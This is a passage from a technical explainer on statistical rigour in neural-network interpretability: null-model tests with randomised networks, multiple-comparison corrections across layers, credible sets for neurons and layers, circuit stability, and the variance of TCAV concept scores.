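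Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, an image model, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The probes explained 88% of the variance in position with the trained network and 33% with an untrained one. But part of this gap came from a fixed regularization penalty, which lowered the scores of the probes on the untrained network more. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the probes on the untrained network explained 66%. On 3D Shapes, the images that Wang and colleagues used to test Gaussian process probes, probes did equally well on trained and untrained networks.

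*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with untrained networks into a hypothesis test. The untrained networks serve as null models, comparison systems that lack the mechanism in question. A researcher gives the network new random weights $B$ times, trains and tests a probe each time, and compares the resulting scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ with the trained network's score $T_{\text{obs}}$:

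$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network were just another random one, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time, whatever the number $B$ of random networks. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.0099 for 100 random networks and 0.5 for one.

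Many comparisons between trained and untrained networks use only one untrained copy of each model. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for interpretable features scored between 0.76 and 0.84 on three trained language models and between 0.60 and 0.68 on one untrained copy of each, where 0.5 is chance. The gap is large, but one copy per model isn't enough to measure how much scores vary among untrained networks.

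The Dead Salmons paper reports three tests, each with 100 randomised networks. In the first, linear probes used BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones at any layer. At the 5% significance level, this means that at each layer, at least five of the 100 randomised networks matched or beat the trained one. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers.

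In the test for parts of speech with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers passed. Probes on the trained network also succeed at the other layers, but this is not evidence that those layers have computed anything about grammar. Much of the part-of-speech information is already available from the token embeddings, and it survives a pass through layers with random weights.

The third test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured only what the layers add. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the improvement was highly significant because the randomised networks varied so little. By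 the final layers, the difference was about 25 times their standard deviation.

The spelling of a place's name also carries a lot of information about its location. Garg predicted the coordinates of places around the world from short sequences of letters in their names, with an $R^2$ of 0.61. Published probes on Llama 2 did clearly better, closing at least 63% of the gap between this baseline and perfect prediction. For places within New York City, the spelling baseline had an $R^2$ of 0.33 (95% interval: 0.29 to 0.37), while the probes scored 0.22 on the 7B model and 0.36 on the 70B model. The New York scores are therefore not evidence that the models have a map of the city.

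If a probe does better on a trained network than on untrained ones, training made the labels easier to read from the activations, but perhaps only by making certain words easier to detect. A text-only baseline helps test for this, especially when the probe is tested on a new kind of text. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, where wording alone predicts truth almost perfectly, and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations. It scored 49%, while the published truth probes, trained and tested in the same way, reached 97%. The probes had clearly learned something about truth that they could not have learned from the wording of the number statements.

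The null model also has to suit the claim. The Dead Salmons paper's other suggested nulls include random rotations of the activations. A rotation doesn't affect the accuracy of a linear probe with an L2 penalty, because the probe's weight vector can be rotated to match. This null can test claims about individual neurons, but not whether a concept is linearly decodable.

### Testing every layer

Researchers usually probe every layer and report the best result, which makes a false discovery more likely. The Dead Salmons paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found small regions of the brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The Dead Salmons paper deliberately repeats this mistake with an untrained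 BERT, and finds that some components of its activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at $p < 0.05$.

Suppose a network has 32 layers, none of which contains the concept, and a researcher tests each at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false hit would be

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81.$$

In a real network, each layer modifies the activations of the layer before it, so the layers are not independent and false hits tend to occur together. The chance of at least one false hit would be 34% if the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, and 5% if they were all identical.

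The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It works however the tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when layers are similar. It also requires many null models. With 32 tests, $1/(B+1)$ can be at most $0.05/32$, so at least 639 randomised networks are needed. With only 100, none of BERT's 12 layers could pass a corrected test, however large its advantage.

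A better method is to compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each randomised network. Some layers score higher than others even without training, so the researcher first converts each score to standard deviations above the randomised networks' mean at that layer. The randomised networks' layers are correlated too, so the comparison accounts for that correlation. Nineteen randomised networks are enough to reach $p = 0.05$. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer using one part of the data and test it on another part.

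Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, made a similar comparison using random directions. In six language models, they estimated a direction that separates prompts about talking to an evaluator from prompts about talking to a real user. They then checked whether activations along this direction predicted how strongly a model's output showed awareness of being tested. The highest correlation across all layers and models was 0.19, in Qwen3-32B, where random directions reached 0.13. In four of the six models, random directions peaked higher than the estimated one. The correlation of 0.19 is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, because random directions can also produce sizable correlations when measured at their best layer.

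### When a probe finds nothing

Failing to beat a null model is evidence that a concept is absent only if the test would probably have detected it had it been present. The probability of detecting a real effect is called the test's power. Suppose that probes on randomised networks average 70% accuracy, that a probe on the trained network would average 72%, and that limited test data give each score a standard deviation of 2 points. To pass at the 5% level, the probe on the trained network has to score above 73.3%, which would happen only about 26% of the time, so the test's power is about 26%. With four times as many test sentences, the standard deviation halves and the power rises to 64%. If the variation comes from differences between the randomised networks instead, adding test sentences will not increase the power.

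BERT's failure on the sentiment test is weak evidence that its training taught it nothing about sentiment. An interval estimate of the difference between trained and untrained networks would be more informative. If the interval included only negligible differences, the researcher could conclude that training added little, but a wide interval would leave the question open.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) comes closer to showing that training added nothing. Probes for a molecule's drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network that designs molecules and 0.581 on untrained copies, with a spread of 0.016 between random seeds. An improvement of 0.05 would have been easy to detect. The probes could still decode drug-likeness from both the trained and untrained networks, so the result is evidence that training didn't contribute, but not that the information is missing.

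Even a precise null result applies only to the kind of probe that produced it. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 32% accuracy, slightly better than chance. A probe that could combine information from many tokens reached 88%. With random labels, this more flexible probe scored only 28%, so flexibility alone does not explain its success.

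A probe can also miss a concept because of how the concept is labelled. Garg re-examined a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour during play. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored 74%. A baseline that labelled each disc by who had placed it, ignoring later colour changes, scored 80%, so the network seemed not to track the changes. But a linear probe for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent scored 99%, against a baseline of 81%.

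A Bayes factor can provide evidence that a concept is absent, which even a large p-value cannot do. For the earlier feature with 20 inputs, the odds below compare a probe that uses the feature with a model in which every label is a coin toss. They assume that the two were equally plausible before seeing the data.

| Prior standard deviation of the weight | Feature matches 16 of 20 labels | Feature matches 10 of 20 labels |
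|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 for presence | about even |
| 1 | 10 to 1 for presence | 2.4 to 1 for absence |
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 for presence | 22 to 1 for absence |
| 100 | 3.7 to 1 for absence | 220 to 1 for absence |

With 10 matches, the feature is useless for predicting these labels, and the Bayes factor correctly favours absence, though how strongly depends almost entirely on the prior. With 16 matches, a standard two-sided test gives $p = 0.012$, but the Bayes factor can favour either presence or absence, depending on the prior.

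The widest prior favours absence even with 16 matches because most of its weights would make the labels almost certain. Four mismatches would then be very improbable, so coin tosses fit the data better. Under the narrowest prior, the effect is so weak that 20 inputs can hardly reveal it. A researcher can choose a prior between these extremes by working out the accuracy it implies. For example, a weight of 1 gives the label that matches the feature a probability of 73%, which is plausible for a weakly represented concept.

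The researcher also has to fix the prior before looking at the labels. If they choose its width to maximise the evidence, as Immer and colleagues did, the width can shrink to zero, which makes the probe identical to the coin-toss model. The Bayes factor for presence can then never fall below 1, so no data could count in favour of absence.

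## Which layers and neurons carry the concept

Once researchers can decode a concept, they often name a layer or a few neurons as its location. A neuron here is one coordinate of an activation, or one unit inside a layer. Researchers can express uncertainty about the layer by giving each layer a probability. For neurons, they can give a probability to each set of neurons, because several neurons may carry a concept together.

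### One probe for every subset of neurons

Multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages, has 768 neurons in each activation. If every set of neurons needs its own probe, testing them all would take $2^{768}$ probes. A greedy search, which starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, needs fewer, but choosing 50 neurons still takes more than 37,000. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) avoid this by training a single probe that works with any subset.

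They treat the subset $C$ as an unknown with a prior $p(C)$ and average the probe's prediction over it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid h) = \sum_{C \subseteq D} p_\theta(y \mid h_C)\,p(C).$$

Here $D$ is the set of all neurons, $h_C$ is the activation with every neuron outside $C$ set to zero, and $\theta$ is the probe's weights, which all subsets share. The prior gives every subset the same probability, so it favors some subset sizes over others. It is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to decide whether to include each neuron, which puts nearly all the prior probability on subsets of 340 to 430 neurons.

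The sum has too many terms to compute, so Stańczak and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead. Let $q(C)$ be any distribution over subsets. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(C)$ turns the sum into an average over $q$. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, so

$$\log \sum_{C} p_\theta(y, C \mid h) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(y, C \mid h)\big] + H(q),$$

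where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$. The closer $q$ is to the posterior over subsets, the smaller the gap between the two sides. Training adjusts both $\theta$ and $q$ to raise the right-hand side, and estimates the average from five random subsets at a time.

The paper tries two forms of $q$. Poisson sampling gives each neuron a weight $w_d$ and includes it, independently of the others, with probability $w_d/(1+w_d)$. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the size of the subset, then draws a subset of that size with probability proportional to the product of its neurons' weights. For three neurons with weights 3, 1 and 1/3, Poisson sampling gives inclusion probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Conditional Poisson sampling with a subset size of one gives 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08.

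The researcher finds the best set of $k$ neurons by running the greedy search on held-out data. Because the prior is uniform, the most probable set of a given size is the one that gives the labels the highest probability. The search now only has to evaluate the same probe again for each candidate.

The search returns one subset with no error bar, and $q$ can't be used to compute one. The bound allows a different subset for every example, whereas a claim about location concerns one subset for all examples. Stańczak and colleagues also multiplied the entropy term by 0.01 because this slightly improved performance. The chosen subset can also include neurons that don't carry the concept. In the two-coordinate example of Haufe and colleagues, the search would first pick the coordinate with the truth signal, then the one that contains only the disturbance.

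### Grammar in multilingual BERT

Stańczak and colleagues tested the method on 29 combinations of a language and a grammatical property, such as tense in Polish, across six languages. They scored each probe by the share of uncertainty about the label that it removes. A score of 1 means the probe removes all the uncertainty, and a negative score means it does worse than knowing only how common each label is. They compared the method with an ordinary linear probe, trained on all 768 neurons and tested with those outside the chosen subset set to zero, and with a probe that models the activations for each label as a Gaussian. The table gives average scores, using 100 random subsets of neurons for each size below 768.

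| Neurons in the subset | Conditional Poisson | Ordinary linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 50 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −1.20 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −61.70 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1,067 |

The ordinary probe scores best only on the full set, which it was trained on. The Gaussian model's huge negative scores come from confident mistakes, although it tended to classify more accurately than the new probe. Sharing weights between subsets also lowers scores. On six of the properties, a probe retrained for every subset of 50 neurons averaged 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the shared one, so the best subset for the shared probe may not be the best overall.

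*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) applied the Poisson version to 43 languages, 14 grammatical categories and three models, selecting the top 50 neurons in the last layer for each language and category. On average, two languages shared about 10 of these 50 neurons, while two random sets of 50 from 768 neurons would share about 3. In multilingual BERT, the overlap for number (singular or plural) was statistically significant in 40% of language pairs, while the overlap for mood (such as indicative or imperative) was significant in none of the 105 pairs.

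An overlap of 10 neurons between two languages is hard to interpret without knowing how many neurons two estimates for the same language share. If they shared only 12, an overlap of 10 would mean the two languages use nearly the same neurons, whereas if they shared 45, it would mean the languages use mostly different ones. A researcher can measure this same-language overlap by splitting one language's data in half and running the whole procedure on each half.

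### Two neurons with the same signal

Repeated estimates can disagree even when every selected neuron carries the concept. Suppose that neurons $a$ and $b$ are exact copies of the feature that matched 16 of 20 labels and so had a Bayes factor of 10 over coin tosses. Suppose also that three hypotheses have equal prior probability, namely that neither neuron carries the concept, only $a$ does, or only $b$ does. Their posterior probabilities are 1/21, 10/21 and 10/21, or about 0.05, 0.48 and 0.48. With more data of the same kind they approach 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so no amount of it favors one neuron over the other.

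The 0.5 comes from the assumption that only one of the two neurons can carry the signal. It does not reflect doubt about whether neuron $a$ carries it, since $a$ predicts the labels just as well with $b$ present or absent. With ten copies, each would get 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would exclude them all.

Geneticists face the same problem, because neighbouring DNA variants are often almost perfectly correlated. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) recommends reporting credible sets. A 95% credible set is a set of variables, as small as possible, that has at least a 95% probability of containing one with a real effect. For the two neurons, the credible set is $\{a, b\}$.

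In one example, variables 1 and 2 are copies of each other, variables 3 and 4 are also copies, and one variable from each pair affects the outcome. Each variable has a probability of 0.5 of being one that does. The probabilities would be the same if the effects came either from 1 and 2 together or from 3 and 4 together, with both options equally likely, so the separate probabilities can't distinguish the two situations. The credible sets $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{3, 4\}$ preserve the information that each pair contains a variable with an effect.

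If the question is where the concept can be decoded, both neurons carry it, and the report should say so. Genetic variants are different because one may cause a disease while its neighbour merely accompanies it, so "one or the other" is the right conclusion for them.

An approximate posterior can also hide the tie between neurons $a$ and $b$. Poisson sampling includes each neuron independently, so it can't represent "exactly one of $a$ and $b$". Its closest approximation includes one neuron with certainty and excludes the other. The result looks conclusive, but another training run could select the other neuron.

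### How stable neuron rankings are

Many neurons are correlated, and ranking methods treat correlated neurons differently. A probe with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight, tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group. An L2 penalty spreads the weight over the group. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ranking methods. In BERT, the top neurons by difference in means overlapped by up to 66% with those from a probe that combined both penalties. The L2 probe's top neurons overlapped by at most 29% with those of any other method.

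Fan and colleagues trained part-of-speech classifiers on sets of 100 BERT neurons. The classifiers averaged 92% accuracy with randomly chosen neurons, compared with 98% for the 100 that the L2 probe ranked highest. A high score from a selected set is therefore weak evidence that the concept is represented in those neurons and not in others.

Rankings also change with the examples. *RACE* (2026) ranks neurons in Qwen3-4B using 378 programming problems, and compares this ranking with those from smaller samples by the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. For the top 1% of neurons in the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), the index was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.82 with 100 and 0.92 with 300. The last figure overstates the stability because the 300 problems are part of the 378. In a protein model studied in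 *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), selections with five random seeds included 9,461 different neurons, but only 3,394 appeared in at least four of the five selections.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measures the ceiling that the multilingual comparison lacks, using Python constructs such as the `for` loop as concepts in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. For each construct, Wilam generated two sets of prompts with different variable names and surrounding code, then selected the 5% of 147,456 neurons that responded most to each set. The two selections for the `for` loop shared 87% of their neurons, compared with 5% expected by chance. However, both prompt sets use the same eight basic code patterns, so the 87% doesn't reflect the variation that new patterns would bring.

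Wilam's choice of scale also affected which neurons were selected. The method measures each neuron's response relative to its usual variation at similar positions in the code. When Wilam defined "similar positions" more coarsely, the new selections shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the old ones. The overlap was below the ceiling for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, depending on the definition.

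A list of neurons may also become outdated as the model trains further. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed the same constructs through training on two trillion tokens, and the selected neurons were still changing at the last checkpoint. The model's performance had settled within the first 4% of training on the 16 constructs for which Wilam could measure it.

### A posterior over layers

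Layers are fewer than neurons, so a posterior over them is easy to calculate. Suppose that probes at three layers have log evidences of −210, −208 and −207.5 on the same 1,000 statements. With equal priors, the probability of each layer is its evidence divided by the total:

$$P(\ell \mid \text{data}) = \frac{e^{\,\log E_\ell}}{\sum_j e^{\,\log E_j}}.$$

Subtracting the largest log evidence from all three and exponentiating gives weights of $e^{-2.5} = 0.08$, $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ and 1, without changing the probabilities. Dividing by their sum, 1.69, gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.36 and 0.59. The second and third layers together have a probability of 0.95, so they form a 95% credible set. Reporting only the third layer would leave out the second, which has a probability of 0.36.

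These probabilities depend heavily on the number of statements. If the average gap per statement stayed the same over 10,000 statements, the third layer would lead the second by 5 instead of 0.5, and its probability would be 0.993. But the gap would still be 0.0005 per statement, which is too small to matter in practice. Dependence between statements can also exaggerate the gaps. If the 1,000 statements were really 250 statements, each in four nearly identical paraphrases, the gaps would be roughly four times too large, and the corrected probabilities would be about 0.22, 0.37 and 0.41.

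The calculation also assumes that exactly one layer holds the concept. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total passed to the next layer, so information usually remains available until a later layer overwrites it. The concept could be decodable at all three layers, and then 0.36 for the second layer would have the same flaw as 0.5 for a duplicated neuron. Wilam found neurons for the `for` loop in all 24 layers of OpenCoder-1.5B. Leaving out the last layer changed which layer responded most for 41% of constructs.

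A posterior over layers makes more sense for a question with only one answer, such as the first layer at which a probe beats its baseline. For most other purposes, a profile is better. It shows the probe's score minus the baseline at every layer, with joint intervals that cover all the true values at once in 95% of repeated studies.

A researcher can compute joint intervals with the bootstrap:

1. Resample the test statements, keeping related ones together, and score every layer on the same resample.
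2. Divide each layer's change in score by its standard error, and record the largest change across layers.
3. Repeat many times, and find the value that the largest change stays below in 95% of resamples.
4. Draw each interval that many standard errors on either side of the score.

The multiplier is about 1.96 for a single layer. It would be 3.16 for 32 independent layers and 2.73 for layers that behave like eight independent ones. Refitting the probes on resampled training statements would also account for variation from training. To compare two layers, the researcher should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores.

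The choice of layer often makes little difference to accuracy. *TRACE* (2026) selects one layer per model for detecting harmful responses. In a repeat with three random seeds on two of those models, each selected layer scored within 0.25 percentage points of the best layer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the peak score across layers with the score of a layer chosen on separate data. The peak was too high by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

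The choice of layer can matter more for other quantities. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures how much worse probes do on medical statements that are not in textbook style. The gap was 0.095 when the researchers picked the best layer for each style, and 0.160 when they picked one layer using textbook wording alone. An interval calculated at a fixed layer omits this variation, so the bootstrap should repeat the choice of layer in every resample.

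A monitor may be able to combine several layers instead of relying on one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) averages the scores of deception probes at six layers, all of which had learned the signal. *Shared Doubt* (2026), which estimates whether a model's answers are correct, finds that weighting all layers equally works about as well as using learned weights, and attributes this partly to redundancy between layers.

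### Circuits as statistical estimates

A circuit adds the connections between components to the list of possible locations. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the search for one as an estimation problem. Take an input $x$ and an altered version $x'$. The effect $S(e, x, x')$ of a connection $e$ is the change in the model's output when that connection alone carries the value it would have had under $x'$. Researchers want the average effect over all inputs of a certain kind, and estimate it from a sample:

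$$\hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x_i').$$

They then keep the connections with the largest estimates.

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. For a typical connection, the effect's standard deviation across individual inputs was about half its mean. With the faster gradient-based approximation that most studies use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

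Averaging over inputs removes much of this noise, but what remains can still change which connections are selected for the circuit. Suppose two connections have true mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation across inputs equal to its mean, and the circuit has room for only one of them. With 100 inputs, each average has a standard error of about 0.1. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection is selected about 36% of the time. A circuit with many connections near the cutoff will therefore change from sample to sample, even if its strongest connections stay.

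To measure this, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples for three models and three tasks. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, which means that circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.790 with new data from the same kind of source and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The higher index for new data is odd, because new data of the same size should vary at least as much as resampled data. The average for paraphrased prompts is not strictly comparable with the others, because it covers only two of the three tasks.

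Changing the settings had a larger effect. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of intervention, and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest index was 0.086 in a task about completing a range of years and 0.071 in a task about working out which person receives something. These circuits are tiny, and their reported sizes imply that the least similar pairs shared 3 connections out of 35 in the first task and 1 out of 14 in the second. In the years task, the two circuits in that pair differed from the full model on almost the same share of inputs, 20% and 19%. This may be because the model has redundant pathways, in which case more data would not resolve the disagreement between the circuits.

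Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This threshold is strict for small circuits, since replacing one connection out of six lowers the index to 0.71. The index also gives weak and strong connections equal weight, so it can be low even when the strong connections stay the same.

Better scoring can reduce the variation between samples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a more accurate gradient method, whose circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the standard method's. But variation between prompt templates remained. For a grammar task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common, so a circuit averaged over both groups would describe neither well.

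Another approach is to leave unstable components undecided. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example with a fixed probability, rerun the search, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component if it appears in more than a set share of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided. On ImageNet photographs, the resulting circuits classified 95% of images correctly using 34% of an image network's components, while the ordinary circuits classified 83% correctly using 70%.

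The method's decisions are proven to stay the same under small edits to the dataset. In the default image settings, with a deletion probability of 0.6 and a threshold of 95%, the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. Drawing a new sample would change far more than that, although larger datasets allow stronger guarantees. The method can also discard neurons that carry the concept when it abstains. If the underlying search keeps only one of two duplicate neurons, each will appear in about half the runs, and the certified circuit will contain neither.

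## Whether the network uses the concept

A network's output may not depend on a concept, even if researchers can decode the concept and have found the layer that carries it. One way to check is to calculate how the output would change if the layer's activation moved slightly along the concept direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for doing this, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It can estimate, for example, whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises a zebra.

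### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Let $f$ be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activation at one layer. At image $i$, the gradient $g_i$ shows how fast this score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If $w$ is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped", the sensitivity of the image is

$$S_i = g_i^\top w.$$

A positive sensitivity means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity. A TCAV score near 1 suggests that stripes raise the zebra score, one near 0 suggests that they lower it, and 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. Only the sign of each sensitivity counts, so a tiny positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

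Any set of pictures produces a CAV, even if the pictures have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random comparison pictures. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

A meaningless concept can pass this test if every run uses the same concept pictures. Suppose the "concept" is 50 random pictures, each run compares them with 300 new random pictures, and the CAV is the difference in means. The 50 pictures then contribute six times as much variance to the sensitivity as the 300 do, and their contribution is identical in every run. If all the zebra images have the same gradient, about 96% of such sets would have scores that differ significantly from 0.5 over 500 runs. A stricter test would repeat the procedure with many random sets in place of the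 concept pictures and rank the real concept's score among theirs.

### From the direction to the sensitivity

Sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's coordinates, so its variance follows directly from the CAV's covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_i) = g_i^\top \Sigma\, g_i.$$

This variance shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparison examples, because $\Sigma$ does. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this on a zebra image.

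Suppose a CAV is $(0.4, 0.2)$, and its coordinates each have variance 0.1 and a covariance of 0.02. An image with gradient $(1, -1)$ has a sensitivity of 0.2. The variance of that sensitivity is $0.1 + 0.1 - 2(0.02) = 0.16$, so its standard error is 0.4. An image with gradient $(1, 1)$ has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.49. The sensitivity is 0.5 standard errors from zero for the first image and about 1.2 for the second, so its sign is less certain for the first image even though both use the same CAV.

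A sensitivity can also be precise even when the estimated direction is imprecise. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 statements per class, the difference in means was 49 degrees from the true direction. But that error was spread over thousands of dimensions, and only the part along the gradient affects the sensitivity. For a gradient of length 1, that part has a standard error of 0.14. If the gradient has a cosine of just 0.1 with the true direction, the sensitivity is 0.8 ± 0.14, which is clearly positive.

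For the difference in means, a researcher doesn't even need the full covariance matrix. It is enough to project every activation onto $g_i$, which turns it into a single number. The sensitivity is the difference between the two groups' averages of these numbers, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance among concept examples}}{n_+} + \frac{\text{variance among comparison examples}}{n_-}}.$$

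### Votes that keep flipping

The TCAV score can stay noisy even as the sensitivities become precise, because it depends only on whether each image's sensitivity is positive. Suppose that an image's sensitivity has a standard error of 0.4 with 100 examples and 0.04 with 10,000. The table gives the chance that the estimated sensitivity is positive.

| True sensitivity | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
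|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | almost 100% |

When the true sensitivity is zero, the vote remains a coin toss with variance 1/4, however much data the researcher collects. When the sensitivity is close to zero, the vote eventually settles, but halving the sensitivity quadruples the number of examples needed.

Adding more zebra images may not help either, because all the votes depend on the same CAV. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 zebra images have a sensitivity of zero. If their gradients are the same, their votes flip together, and the TCAV score has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.007 if the votes flipped independently. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the lasting variance of TCAV scores to such borderline images, whose votes remain correlated as the CAV improves.

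The size of the effect varied a lot in their experiments. One experiment used CAVs from logistic regression on a layer of a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Their fitted curve implies that the variance of the TCAV score fell only 2.3-fold, instead of 30-fold, as the number of comparison examples rose from 10 to 300. The curve levels off at a standard deviation of 0.15, enough to turn a score of 0.7 into 0.55. The curve for a layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 levels off at 0.04.

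Borderline inputs probably explain only part of this. In the same BERT layer, the variance of the logistic CAV also levelled off above zero, so the direction itself still varied. With the difference in means, the fitted floor for the TCAV score was practically zero. The curves stop at 300 examples, so they can't show whether any of these plateaus would last.

### A smooth vote

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The parameter $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the penalty of the same name, sets how steeply the vote rises from 0 to 1. A very large $\alpha$ restores the yes-or-no vote, and an $\alpha$ near zero gives every image a vote of about 0.5.

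One choice of $\alpha$ makes the vote a probability. Assume that the estimate $S_i$ has a Gaussian distribution around the true sensitivity $\mu_i$, with standard error $\mathrm{SE}_i$. Under a flat prior, the posterior for $\mu_i$ is a Gaussian centred on $S_i$ with the same standard error, so

$$P(\mu_i > 0 \mid S_i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\mathrm{SE}_i}\right), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}_i}.$$

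The image with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.4 counts as $\Phi(0.5) = 0.69$ instead of 1. The other image, at 0.6 ± 0.49, counts as 0.89. The ordinary TCAV score for the two images is 1, and the smooth score is 0.79.

The flat prior affects these probabilities because it makes enormous sensitivities as plausible as small ones. If a researcher expected most concepts to have little effect and instead used a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, the first image's probability would fall from 0.69 to 0.64.

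The average of these probabilities over a class is the expected share of images with a positive sensitivity, but it doesn't show how uncertain that share is. If 100 images all have a probability of 0.69 and identical gradients, the true share is 1 with probability 0.69 and 0 otherwise. A researcher can get an interval for the share by drawing many vectors from a Gaussian with mean $w$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and computing the ordinary TCAV score for each.

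The other choice, $\alpha = 1/(\mathrm{SE}_i\sqrt{s-1})$, imitates the usual practice of splitting the data into $s$ batches, training a CAV on each and averaging the TCAV scores. With five batches, it makes the vote half as steep and gives the first image 0.60. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under their Gaussian model, the resulting score is the average that batches would give if the CAV from all the data were held fixed. It therefore has the same mean as the batch method but doesn't depend on how the data happen to be split. When the true sensitivity is zero, its variance is about a third lower than the batch method's.

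Neither choice makes the variance vanish when the true sensitivity is zero. The ratio $S_i/\mathrm{SE}_i$ then has a standard normal distribution at every sample size, so the calibrated vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance stays at 1/12, a third of the ordinary vote's, however much data is added. The variance would vanish if $\alpha$ stayed fixed as the data grew, but the score would then measure the size of the sensitivity instead of the probability that it is positive.

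### Tests on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs labelled with species and attributes. They used ten attributes and ten species, and computed CAVs from 40, 160 or 400 examples, with 250 redraws for each setting. They took the sign of the sensitivity along a reference direction, estimated from separate data, as the correct answer for each image.

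Ordinary TCAV had the most variable scores at every sample size. The version that imitates five batches had the least variable scores, and its average closely matched the batch method's. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so it is of little use to a researcher who only wants to know which concepts rank highest.

Which version was more accurate depended on the reference direction. The calibrated version did best when the reference was the difference between all photographs with the attribute and all those without it. But some attributes are more common in certain species, so this direction partly reflects species. When the reference gave each species equal weight, the flatter, more cautious version generally did better. Against this second reference, the errors of some smooth scores rose slightly with more data, because the extra examples reduced the sampling error but not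 the influence of species.

### Many runs or one

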